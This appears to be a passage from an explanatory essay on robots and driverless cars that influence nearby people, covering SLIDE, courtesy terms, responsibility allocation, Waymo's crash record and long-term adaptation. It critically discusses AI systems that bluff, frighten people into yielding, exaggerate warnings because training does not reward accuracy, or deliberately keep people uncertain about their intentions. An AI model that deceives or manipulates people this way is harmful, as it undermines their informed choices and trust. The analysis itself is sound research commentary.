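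Sadigh and colleagues then tested the planner with people in a driving simulator and concluded that the car could bring about the changes it planned for. Dragan reports that the car also achieved a significantly higher R_R than one that treated people as obstacles. This was early evidence that the model worked with real people. But R_R measures how well the car meets its own objective, and optimising it better can turn an overcautious car into an aggressive one. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) added a term for courtesy to address this.

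*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) extended the idea by adding a game that looks further ahead. In an overtaking test, a planner with a short horizon sped up behind the other car, then braked and stayed behind it. A planner with the longer game could tailgate the other car to get its driver to change lanes. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) allows for people who begin as leaders and become followers. The robot estimates the person's current role and predicts how each of its own plans would change it, although its model of how readily people switch may be wrong.

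A car can also influence someone in order to learn about them. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inched forward at a junction to find out whether the other driver would let it through. The car's score included a reward for reducing its uncertainty, measured in bits. If the car gives equal probability to a driver being attentive or distracted, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the driver's reaction raises one of those probabilities to 90 per cent, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the reward is 0.53. Probing identified driving style and attention significantly better than watching alone.

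### When the driver does not yield

The plan to merge in front works only if the driver brakes. Suppose a second driver is looking at a phone and has not seen the car. Their R_H may be the same as the first driver's, but they will keep going. The planner has only one model of the driver, so it predicts that both will brake and merges into the second driver's path.

Averaging over the two kinds of driver does not remove the danger. With the scores in the table, merging in front still has the higher average score if fewer than about 3 per cent of drivers keep going. A designer could lower that threshold by setting the crash penalty above 100, but the robot would still be taking a chance on the driver's response.

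Replanning helps only if the robot still has somewhere to go. Suppose its lane is about to end. It is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Another car is just behind it in the next lane. If that driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds, the gap grows by 6 metres and the robot can move over. Suppose also that the robot needs those two seconds, in which it covers 40 metres, to find out whether the driver is making room:

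| Robot starts to edge over | First driver brakes | Second driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m before the lane ends | Robot merges | Robot stops with 10 m to spare |
| 60 m before the lane ends | Robot merges | Robot reaches the end of the lane at 14 m/s |

If a driver won't yield, the last 40 metres of the lane are in the unsafe set. The robot that starts late enters them after one second but learns that the driver won't yield only after two. A planner that expects every driver to brake has no reason to start early, and it may prefer to start late because it can then pass more of the queue.

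Starting late can also put more pressure on the other driver, who may decide that a car with plenty of road left can fall back but has little choice except to make room for one that is running out of road. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) notes that the most influential actions are often those that can lead to states where no safe action exists.

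Errors in R_H can make a robot too cautious as well as too aggressive. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) compared a driver model of this kind with recordings of real traffic. For its speed, the model came much closer to other cars than people did. A robot that planned with this model would overestimate how aggressively people drive and could become too cautious.

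### Predictions that depend on the robot's plan

A designer can keep the worst-case game but limit the opponent to likely actions, as in Tian and colleagues' driving filter. Bajcsy's lecture describes another version, *Deception Game* (2023) by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in which a neural network trained on traffic recordings predicts a driver's next actions from what has happened so far. But the prediction does not depend on what the robot is about to do, so the robot cannot account for how its next action would influence the driver.

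Suppose a person and a robot arm are reaching for mugs and bottles on a table, and the person always takes the kind of object that the robot leaves. If the robot took a bottle in half of the recordings, a predictor that isn't given the robot's plan will rate the person as equally likely to reach for a mug or a bottle, so the robot has to guard against both. If the predictor is given the robot's plan to take a bottle, it can predict that the person will almost certainly take a mug.

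Conditional behaviour prediction uses the robot's future plan as an input when predicting what a person will do. It became established in driving research, where large collections of recordings exist. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts it for tasks with little data. The method separates what the person wanted before considering the robot from what they will choose after considering it. Suppose the robot believes there is a 60 per cent chance that someone wants the mug and a 40 per cent chance that they want the bottle. If the robot goes for the mug, it expects 70 per cent of people who wanted the mug to switch to the bottle, and 95 per cent of those who wanted the bottle to stay with it. The probability that the person ends up with the bottle is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 80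 per cent.

Their robot uses such predictions to choose its goal. If the person seems to have decided, it picks the goal least likely to change their mind. If the person seems to hesitate, it picks a goal that should steer them towards the choice with the shortest total distance for the two of them. In a test with users, this improved the collaboration by objective measures and in the users' opinion.

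The robot infers that the person is undecided if the confidence parameter β is low for every goal on its list. This assumes that the list is complete. If the person is heading for a coffee machine that isn't on the list, this robot would try to lead them somewhere else, whereas Fisac and colleagues' robot would keep a greater distance.

### How SLIDE keeps a way out

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy's method, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), combines conditional prediction with the game against an opponent. It lets a robot influence a person only while the robot has a safe alternative in case the person doesn't go along. In their simulated task, a robot arm and a person's arm reach across a table with two mugs and two bottles. Neither knows which object the other will choose. The robot may take any of the four but must not touch the person.

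SLIDE starts with a neural network that predicts the person's actions over the next second. Its inputs are the last second of both hands' movements, the positions and types of the objects, and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It outputs a set of possible behaviours, such as carrying on towards the bottle or switching to a mug, each with a probability.

These predictions limit the forces that the opponent in the game can use. The method drops behaviours whose probability is below a threshold ε. Within each remaining behaviour it keeps all sufficiently likely movements, and the smallest and largest joint forces among them set the opponent's range. For example, suppose the person's joint can exert anything from −10 to 10 units. Switching to the mug has a probability of 70 per cent and involves forces from −2 to 3, carrying on towards the bottle has 25 per cent and forces from 1 to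 6, and a sudden jerk backwards has 5 per cent and forces from −9 to −6. With ε at 10 per cent, the opponent may use any force from −2 to 6. The robot must therefore stay safe even if the person ignores its influence and carries on towards the bottle, but it is not required to stay safe if they jerk backwards.

The state also includes the robot's belief about these behaviours, which adds 15 numbers to the 24 from physical measurements. When the arm starts towards the bottle, the robot may be unsure whether the person will give way, so the opponent's range is wide. If the person has turned towards the mug half a second later, the range narrows. Because the belief is in the state, the calculation can anticipate this change instead of assuming that the wide range will last. The opponent's moves also alter the belief, so the robot has to prepare for someone who seems to give way and then changes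 course.

Pandya and colleagues use signs opposite to those for the braking robot. With the earlier signs, the equation is

V = min{ ℓ, max{ r, max over a of min over h of V(next state) } }

As before, ℓ is the margin to a collision, a is the robot's action and h is the person's, which must now lie in the predicted range. The new term r is negative until the robot's hand reaches an object. V is 0 or more if the robot can reach an object without a collision whatever the opponent does within that range. If V is below 0, the robot cannot be sure of this and the state is unsafe. (That includes states in which the robot could avoid the person forever but never reach anything.)

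Suppose the hand is 0.20 metres short of the bottle, so r is −0.20, and has a collision margin of 0.15 metres. If the best action leads to a V of 0.02 even after the person's worst reply, the present V is also 0.02 and the robot can continue. If the person could cut across and lower the best reachable value to −0.05, V is −0.05, so a robot that computes V correctly would have chosen another object before reaching this position. The calculation ends when the hand reaches an object, so it doesn't cover lifting the bottle and drawing the arm back.

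A state with 39 numbers is too large for a grid, so two neural networks learn by playing against each other, one controlling the robot and the other an adversarial person. Whenever the adversary picks a force outside the predicted range, the program moves it back inside. A third network learns V. Training took 61 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 hours for the full worst-case game. During training, the predictor is given a plan to reach directly for the nearest object, though the robot may end up doing something else. The trained robot network controls the arm the whole time, unlike a filter that takes over only at the boundary.

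### Faster reaches and a few more collisions

Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials with each of five control methods. A trial counted as unfinished if the robot had not reached an object after 15 seconds.

| Control method | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Simple hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
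| Worst-case game | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Game with predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than either of the other games. Ordinary predictions saved only a tenth of a second over the worst-case game, so nearly all the gain came from making the predictions depend on the robot's plan. In one trial, the SLIDE robot went straight for a bottle, and the simulated person, who had wanted a bottle, switched to a mug after 1.2 seconds. The worst-case robot, from the same starting position, held its arm back until the person was out of the way.

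The collision rates of the three games are too close to rank. SLIDE had five more collisions in 1,000 trials than the worst-case game, which could easily be chance. If the difference is real, 1,000 reaches with SLIDE save about 700 seconds and add five collisions, or one for every 140 seconds saved. Whether that is acceptable depends on how hard the arms hit each other, which the figures don't include. None of these robots is strictly guaranteed to avoid collisions. If the worst-case game were solved exactly, its robot would never collide from a safe starting position, so its 14 collisions must come from errors in the learned networks or from starting positions that were already unsafe.

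The predictors' output helps to explain the speed. Each of the person's two joints could exert forces across a range of 20 units. With ordinary predictions, the robot had to guard against 12.3 units of that range for one joint and 12.7 for the other. With conditional predictions, these figures fell to 7.8 and 8.3. Surprisingly, the advantage was smallest around the moments when the person changed their mind, with 12.7 and 12.9 units for conditional predictions and 13.8 and 13.6 for ordinary ones. Most of the reduction came at other times, when a predictor given the robot's plan could predict with more certainty that the person would carry on as before.

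### Simulated people who don't go along

The person in these trials followed a rule that the researchers had written. The person inferred which object the robot wanted and, if it was the same type as their own, switched to the object the robot seemed least likely to want. The same rule generated the recordings that trained the predictor, so the main comparison tested SLIDE on the behaviour it had learned.

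Pandya and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of behaviour that the predictor had not seen. One was a stubborn person who never changed their mind. In this case, SLIDE's collision rate was 1.8 per cent, and the average time rose only to 2.0 seconds. In one trial, the robot first tried to get the stubborn person to switch, then gave up and took a different bottle. It could do so because the actions the game allowed the opponent still included carrying on.

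The second kind of person always went for whatever the robot seemed to be going for. The collision rate doubled to 3.8 per cent, because this person often did the opposite of what the predictor had learned and so acted outside the range that the robot was guarding against. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case controller when predictions are poor, which resembles what Tian and colleagues' driving filter does when β falls. They don't report how the worst-case controller performs with this kind of person, so it is unclear how many of the extra collisions a switch would prevent.

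No real person took part, and the simulated arms had only two joints each and moved in a flat plane. The robot's arm was the stronger of the two. A real person might freeze when the robot's arm comes towards them, or knock over a mug while pulling back. They might also reach for the same bottle because they haven't been watching the robot. They would then act much like the stubborn person in the test, but may move suddenly if they look up late.

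### From movements to advice

SLIDE became part of a doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025). The thesis starts from the harm that social media recommendation systems have done by influencing people, and looks for ways robots could influence people for the better. It covers how a robot can try to change a person's next action, their goal or their whole strategy for a task within a single interaction. It leaves repeated interactions, in which people may learn to resist, to future work.

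The thesis also extends the approach to language models. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver steering a vehicle around obstacles and an assistant that could only give advice, using language models for both. The researchers told the assistant which way the driver should steer, and it had to phrase this so that the driver would act on it. The assistant learned from how close the vehicle came to obstacles and the edge of the road.

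When the assistant spoke only if the driver was about to do something dangerous, the share of drives that ended in failure fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. The assistant intervened in 62 per cent of time steps. With another driver, who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the failure rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. In an example with that driver, the assistant stressed the danger of the obstacle and wrote the recommended action in capital letters.

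The obstacle in the example was real, but the assistant's safety training does not reward accuracy. If an exaggerated warning kept the vehicle on the road more often, training would favour it. A real driver who noticed the exaggeration might start ignoring the assistant, but that would show up only over many drives.

### Influence without agreement

Drivers constantly influence one another without asking permission. A driver who indicates and edges over makes the car behind slow down, and one who waits at a junction influences the others by letting them go first. A robot near people will therefore influence them whatever it does, so on a public road it could not follow a rule that it must get their agreement first.

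Some influence is hard to object to even if the person doesn't notice it. Dragan describes a robot that hands people objects to put away. People tend to take a mug in whatever way is most comfortable at first, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it on the shelf. The robot holds the mug so that the most comfortable grip also lets them shelve it comfortably. It uses the same nested optimisation as the merging car, but its objective is the person's comfort. Most people would probably be pleased to find out what the robot had been doing.

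A person who reaches for a bottle but ends up with a mug has less reason to welcome the robot's influence. SLIDE saved time by influencing people, but it caused no fewer collisions than the worst-case game, in which the robot waits, so physical safety can't justify the influence. Safety is a stronger justification for the driving assistant, because its advice did prevent crashes. A driver who is about to hit something has no time to discuss whether they want to be persuaded, and almost anyone would agree afterwards that they did.

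It also matters whether the person can refuse. SLIDE has an advantage here over a car that merges at the last moment, because the robot is supposed to have another safe option if the person keeps reaching for the bottle, so refusing should not get them hurt. But the person doesn't know that, and they may pull back for fear of being hit when they see an arm moving quickly towards the object they wanted. A robot can make someone give way by frightening them, even if they are physically free to refuse.

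The planners do not distinguish an honest signal from a bluff. A car that backs up at a junction is signalling honestly, because it will let the other driver go first. But a robot could also reach for a bottle it doesn't need, so that the person takes one mug and leaves the other free. The nested optimisation would choose this bluff if it raised the robot's score. A designer could forbid bluffing by letting the robot start only movements it would be prepared to finish, though this would sacrifice some speed.

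It is easier to tell a robot's owner about its influence than to tell other people who encounter it. The owner of a kitchen robot could read that it tries to steer people's choices, and could switch this off. A guest in the kitchen, or a driver in the lane next to a self-driving car, will not have read anything. The European Union's Machinery Regulation doesn't help either of them, because its duty to explain what a machine will do covers only operators. The manufacturer could put a notice on the back of the car saying that it will edge into gaps but always gives way if others don't make room. The notice would be honest, but drivers who believed it would have less reason to make room.

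## Coordination that leaves other people worse off

A driverless car that merges only when the driver behind makes room can avoid every collision and still leave that driver worse off. The driver may lose a few seconds and have to brake hard, and the car's planner doesn't account for either unless its designer programs it to. Road users constantly get in one another's way, so no designer can eliminate this inconvenience. The designer has to decide how much of it a robot may cause and what to measure it against.

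### A penalty for inconvenience

The courtesy term that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2018 puts a price on inconvenience. Their car has an estimate of the other driver's cost, which adds up things like lost speed, jerky motion and closeness to other cars. For every plan it considers, the car predicts how the driver would respond and what cost they would bear. It then compares this with the lowest cost the driver could have had if the car had behaved differently:

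courtesy term = max{ 0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative }

total cost = car's own cost + λ × courtesy term

The number λ sets how much the car cares. At 0 the car is selfish.

Take a driver who is travelling at 20 metres per second and wants to stay at that speed, and let her cost be the square of the speed she loses. If the car cuts in close, she slows by 4 metres per second, which costs her 16. If the car speeds up first and leaves a larger gap, she slows by 1, which costs her 1. If it merges behind her, she loses nothing. In the alternative she drives on undisturbed at a cost of 0. The car's own costs, for effort and delay, are invented for the example:

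| Plan | Car's own cost | Driver's extra cost | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 160 |
| Leave a larger gap | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Merge behind | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The car cuts in close if λ is below 0.4, leaves a larger gap if λ is between 0.4 and 6, and merges behind her if λ is above 6.

Sun and colleagues saw the same kind of change in simulation. When both cars started at the equivalent of 8.5 metres per second, raising λ made the robot car leave a larger gap until the human driver no longer had to brake. At 9 metres per second, the courteous car merged behind the driver instead. At a junction, the selfish car turned left across an oncoming driver, who had to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle for the driver to pass. The simulated driver followed the same model that the car used for its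 predictions, so these runs don't show how real drivers would respond.

To test whether people drive courteously, Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes from recordings of a Californian highway. They used 100 to fit two models of what drivers care about, one with a courtesy term and one without. On the other 53, the model with the courtesy term produced paths that were much closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This supports the idea that drivers consider one another, although leaving room for the car behind also protects a driver from being hit. Sun and colleagues add that a good description of human drivers may not be what we want a car to imitate. A designer could set λ higher than the value that fits human drivers, particularly when the car has no passengers.

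### What the car is compared with

In the merge, any sensible alternative lets the driver carry on undisturbed. In other situations, the three alternatives that Sun and colleagues consider can lead to different outcomes for the driver. The robot car could be absent from the road, do whatever is best for the other driver, or keep doing what it was doing.

They disagree when a driver wants to turn right onto a road along which the robot car is approaching from the left. If the robot goes first, say, the driver waits 4 seconds. If the robot slows down to let the driver out, it loses 3 seconds itself. With costs in seconds and λ at 1, the totals are:

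| Alternative | Driver's wait in the alternative | Total if robot goes first | Total if robot yields | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 0 s | 4 | 3 | Yields |
| Robot helps the driver | 0 s | 4 | 3 | Yields |
| Robot carries on as before | 4 s | 0 | 3 | Goes first |

Going first is therefore selfish by two of the standards and perfectly courteous by the other. The simulated car made the same choices.

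The result depends on the zero in the formula. The driver would save 4 seconds if the car yielded instead of carrying on. Without the zero, the car would get credit for that saving and yield. Sun and colleagues left the credit out deliberately, citing psychology research showing that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They conclude that a car should take more care to avoid causing inconvenience than to do favours.

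Each alternative has an awkward consequence. If the robot is compared with an absent one, a driver stuck behind a robot car that keeps to the speed limit can count as inconvenienced. If it is compared with a perfectly helpful robot, the passenger's claim to the road counts only through the car's own cost function. Comparing it with a robot that carries on favours whatever it was already doing. Because the planner renews the comparison at every step, once a car has begun to cut in, the rest of the manoeuvre can count as carrying on.

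### Courtesy to one person at another's expense

In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane, and it had to pull into the oncoming lane to get past. The selfish car pulled out at once and made an oncoming driver brake, while the courteous car waited. When Sun and colleagues added another car behind the robot and set λ high enough, the robot backed up to block that car until the oncoming driver had gone by. Its courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, so holding up the car behind incurred no courtesy penalty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior may not be practical on real roads, but suggest it could suit places where people have priority over machines.

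The obvious fix is to add a courtesy term for everyone affected. Suppose a car could stop to let a woman out of a side street, saving her 10 seconds but delaying each of the five drivers behind it by 4 seconds. With a courtesy term only for her, the car would stop. Adding terms for the other drivers would make it drive on, because their combined delay of 20 seconds is more than the 10 seconds she would save.

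In a plain sum, many trivial delays can outweigh one serious one. Thirty drivers who would each lose a second count for more than a man on crutches who has been waiting 25 seconds to cross. If the designer squares each delay before adding, as in the merge example, his 625 outweighs their 30. Sun and colleagues leave courtesy towards several people at once to later work, and note that being courteous to everyone becomes difficult when many people are on the road.

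### Dividing the duty to avoid a conflict

To be courteous, the robot has to know what the other person wants and how much they mind each kind of inconvenience. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) aims to use less information. It considers how far each party departs from what it would have done alone, and defines a party's responsibility as its willingness to make that departure.

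Their method uses a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the margin to a collision may shrink. Picture a robot and a porter walking towards each other in a hospital corridor, each at 1.5 metres per second. The margin is 4 metres, and the rule allows it to shrink by at most half its present size per second, or 2 metres per second. They are closing at 3, so between them they have to give up 1 metre per second. In simplified form, the split is the one that minimises

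w_robot × d_robot² + w_porter × d_porter²

where d is the speed each gives up and the weights w add up to 1. A high weight makes it expensive for that party to change its plan, so the party with the higher weight has less responsibility. If the porter has a weight of 0.8 and the robot 0.2, the porter slows by 0.2 metres per second and the robot by 0.8.

To learn the weights from recordings, Remy and colleagues assume what each party wanted to do and search for the weights that best reproduce what it did. If a porter walks at 1.3 metres per second past a robot moving at 0.7, and both wanted to move at 1.5, the porter must have had a weight of 0.8. But if he never wanted to walk faster than 1.3, he gave up nothing and the robot did all the avoiding. The recordings don't show what drivers wanted either, so the researchers had to write rules for that by hand.

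They tested the method on pairs of people who had to swap lanes within a short distance in a driving simulator. A neural network set each car's share of responsibility based on the cars' relative positions and speeds. In the recordings, a faster car coming from behind usually overtook and the slower one gave way, so the network gave the slower car more responsibility. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other. The network averaged over these cases and always split the responsibility equally, even though the drivers rarely did.

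In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) deal with this by predicting a range of possible splits of responsibility and their probabilities. They used five minutes of drone footage of a busy junction and considered up to six cars at a time. In one scene, a car arrived while another was already waiting its turn. At first the model predicted that the newcomer might speed up or slow down. As the newcomer got closer, the model assigned it more of the duty to wait, as most drivers would.

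There is no record of the true shares, so the researchers tested how well the estimated shares predicted where cars went. One version of the model was off by an average of 0.21 metres over the next second. Assuming that every driver headed for their desired speed gave an error of 0.41 metres, and a network that predicted the drivers' actions directly had an error of 0.14 metres. A robot that needs only a forecast is better off with the direct network. The shares are useful for explaining who is giving way to whom, but they depend on the researchers' assumption that everybody wanted to drive at 10 metres per second. A driver who slowed down for her own comfort would therefore look as if she were yielding.

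Learned shares of responsibility also reflect what drivers do, which may not be fair. If drivers of fast cars routinely force slower cars to give way, a model trained on their behavior will assign the slower cars most of the responsibility for avoiding a crash. An engineer who builds those shares into a robot endorses that practice, perhaps without noticing.

### Robots that give way too much

Sharing the work of avoiding a collision only succeeds if both parties expect the same split. In the corridor, if the robot and the porter each expect to do 20 per cent of the avoiding, they slow down by a combined 0.4 metres per second when they need to slow by 1. If each expects to do 80 per cent, they slow by 1.6 and both lose a little time. Expecting too much of the other party is the dangerous mistake, so designers have good reason to make robots err towards giving way.

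A robot that always errs in that direction may stop altogether. For example, a car that needs a 6-second gap to turn left without slowing anyone down will never turn if oncoming cars arrive every 4 seconds. If it were willing to delay one oncoming driver by 2 seconds, it could go, and so could the ten drivers stuck behind it. A courtesy term for the oncoming driver alone makes this worse, because a large λ keeps the car waiting and the term ignores the drivers behind it.

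Deference can also be confusing. In their review of driving as a social activity, Wang and colleagues describe a car that waits a full three seconds at every stop sign, leaving others wondering why it doesn't go. A car that hesitates between going and yielding is worse, and they warn it can cause accidents as well as traffic jams. They attribute such problems to the difference between traffic law and the informal customs people follow on the road. They think a car should understand these customs and make its intentions easy to read, though they don't recommend breaking the law.

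A stationary car is close to ideal for avoiding collisions, but it can block a fire engine behind it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, addressed this in new rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that local emergency officials can now mark out an area electronically and order driverless cars to keep out. Companies must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. They must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and give them a way to take manual control of a car. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company that violates an order to keep out.

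Although two minutes is a short time for a car to drive away, it is a long wait for an ambulance trying to get past. A car that has stopped because its software cannot interpret the scene may also be unable to follow an order to leave, which is presumably why the rules require a manual override and a quick answer from a human.

### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest public record for comparing a robot's crashes with people's. It reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 841 injury crashes avoided. The count includes injuries to anyone involved,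 whoever was at fault.

Waymo based its human benchmark on police reports, corrected for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark leaves out freeways. Conditions vary a good deal between cities, and the reduction ranged from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

Independent researchers have found a similar pattern in older data. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, though they had more in Austin. Waymo's own newer figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses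 cover different years and count different crashes, so they don't contradict each other.

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. The table compares the number of injury crashes with what Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
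| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Waymo had only 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than expected from human drivers. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. If driverless cars stopped when the people behind did not expect it, the effect would probably appear in rear-end crashes, but the counts don't show which vehicle hit the other or why.

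The comparison also only counts crashes that involve contact with the Waymo car. If a Waymo car brakes suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the analysis leaves the crash out. Police data don't list human-driven vehicles that weren't touched in a crash, so counting such cases only for Waymo would be unfair. But leaving them out means the comparison misses some of the harm that any car can do by making others react. It also misses people who brake, wait or take another route without crashing.

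Even with these gaps, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. But people would still have reason to object to a robot that achieved this by stopping in everyone's way, and we can't tell from a crash rate whether it did. Waymo says that the analysis doesn't establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses a separate assessment before releasing new software.

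### A hazard without a crash

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and later resumed them in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents before the suspension in which cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered work zones. Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars.

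According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day in San Francisco, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all Californian freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that restrictions and corrections made after similar incidents on 18 May had not prevented the new ones.

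Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it paused freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Its cars still drive on ordinary streets in California, and the freeway ban there will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

The crash analysis and the bar do not conflict. The 82 per cent figure comes from a comparison with city streets, so it is weak evidence about freeways. Even a freeway comparison would not have counted these incidents, because nobody was hurt. Serious crashes are also rare (Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles), so a regulator who waited for enough work-zone injuries to prove a difference would have to let workers get hurt first. In effect, the DMV added entering an occupied work zone to the failure set, whether or not the car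 hits anyone.

The workers are worse off even when every car misses them, because they rely on drivers obeying the signs and have to keep watching for traffic if some don't. The patrol cars were signalling everyone to wait to protect anyone on the road ahead, and a car that slips past them saves a few seconds by putting those people at risk. The video shows what the car did but not why. It may have recognised the traffic break and misjudged it, or mistaken the patrol cars for slow vehicles, and each fault would need a different repair.

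California's new rules will soon give regulators more than crash data. They require companies to report how often their driverless cars become immobilised, brake hard or suffer system failures, and they let the police issue a notice when one commits a moving violation. Reports of immobilised cars should show more clearly how often these cars block a road. The braking reports will be less helpful if they cover only the driverless car, because when it cuts in front of somebody, the other driver has to brake.

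## How people adapt to a robot over time

A driver who meets a merging robot car for the first time will probably brake to let it in. By the twentieth time, she knows what the car is about to do and may speed up to close the gap. The car's model of human drivers, which was accurate at first, still predicts that she will brake. Drivers may also learn to cut in front of a robot car that always gives way, and someone who has seen a robot stop for them a hundred times may no longer look up when it approaches.

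A robot that estimates the confidence parameter β would detect that its predictions had become poor, but β does not indicate why the driver changed. The robot could not infer that she had learned to speed up because of its earlier merges, or that merging less often might have kept her cooperative.

### Modelling how a person's strategy changes

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) has the robot plan for changes in how people respond to it. The paper defines a robot as influencing a person only if the person behaves differently from before and the robot earns a higher total reward than it did with its old behaviour. If a car's constant merging made drivers more aggressive and the car did worse as a result, this would not count as influence, although other road users would have good reason to worry about it.

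Their model has three parts. The first, s, is the physical state, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. The second, z, is the person's current strategy, for example whether they are driving defensively or aggressively. The third, φ, holds the rules by which they choose a strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges". With a for the robot's action and h for the person's, the last two parts change as follows:

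next z = g_short(s, a, h, z, φ)

next φ = g_long(s, a, h, φ)

The robot can measure s but has to infer z and φ from what the person does. It keeps a belief over z and φ and looks for the actions that maximize total expected reward across all encounters. Control theorists call this a mixed-observability Markov decision process because only part of the state can be measured directly.

One simulated driver in the paper adapts to the robot car by simple rules. He normally responds to the car, but if it has merged in front of him in more than three of the last six encounters, he starts to drive as the leader and expects the car to respond to him. A crash makes him defensive again. A car that merges every time will face an aggressive driver from the fifth encounter on. If it merges only every second time, it never exceeds three merges in six encounters, so he stays cooperative and the car can merge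 in 50 of 100 encounters.

In simulation, a robot that planned with the full model slowed such drivers down more and had fewer collisions than one that treated each encounter as a separate game. This was expected, because the full model already included the two roles the drivers switched between.

Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplifications of their model. If they leave out φ and set z equal to the robot's own plan, which the modelled driver can see, the model reduces to the nested optimisation used for the merging cars of 2016. If they instead keep φ constant and assume that the robot will know everything about the person one step later, and so has no reason to probe, it reduces to methods that learn from data how a person's strategy changes from one encounter to the next. Neither kind of method allows the person's rules to change.

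### Influence that wears off

Sagheb and colleagues tested how long the nested optimisation works on real people, with 45 participants online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person met the robot car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's goal was to slow people down. Its reward at each moment was the negative of the person's speed, minus 10 points for a collision. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Those online watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass, while those in the simulator drove with a steering wheel and pedals.

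The online participants passed the car more often in their last encounters than in their first (p < 0.001). The roundabout was an exception, because people had rarely yielded there to begin with. In the simulator, drivers in all three settings got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. They had practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills probably don't explain the change. But the score rewarded them for getting past and nobody could be hurt, so drivers on a real road might keep yielding for longer.

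The researchers then built a drone that tries to stop people from learning what it wants. Its reward includes a bonus for the person's uncertainty:

reward = progress − collision penalty + λ × person's uncertainty about the drone's objective

The bonus is largest when the person thinks the drone is as likely to give way as not. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way while the person was still some distance away and giving way only when they were close.

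Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone crossed their path. Each person met the unpredictable drone 25 times and a drone using the older method, which always gave way at the same distance, 25 times. The drone spent significantly more time flying backwards to let people pass when it used the older method (p < 0.001). With that method, the time also rose between the first eight and the last eight encounters, as if people had learned to insist on going first, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.09).

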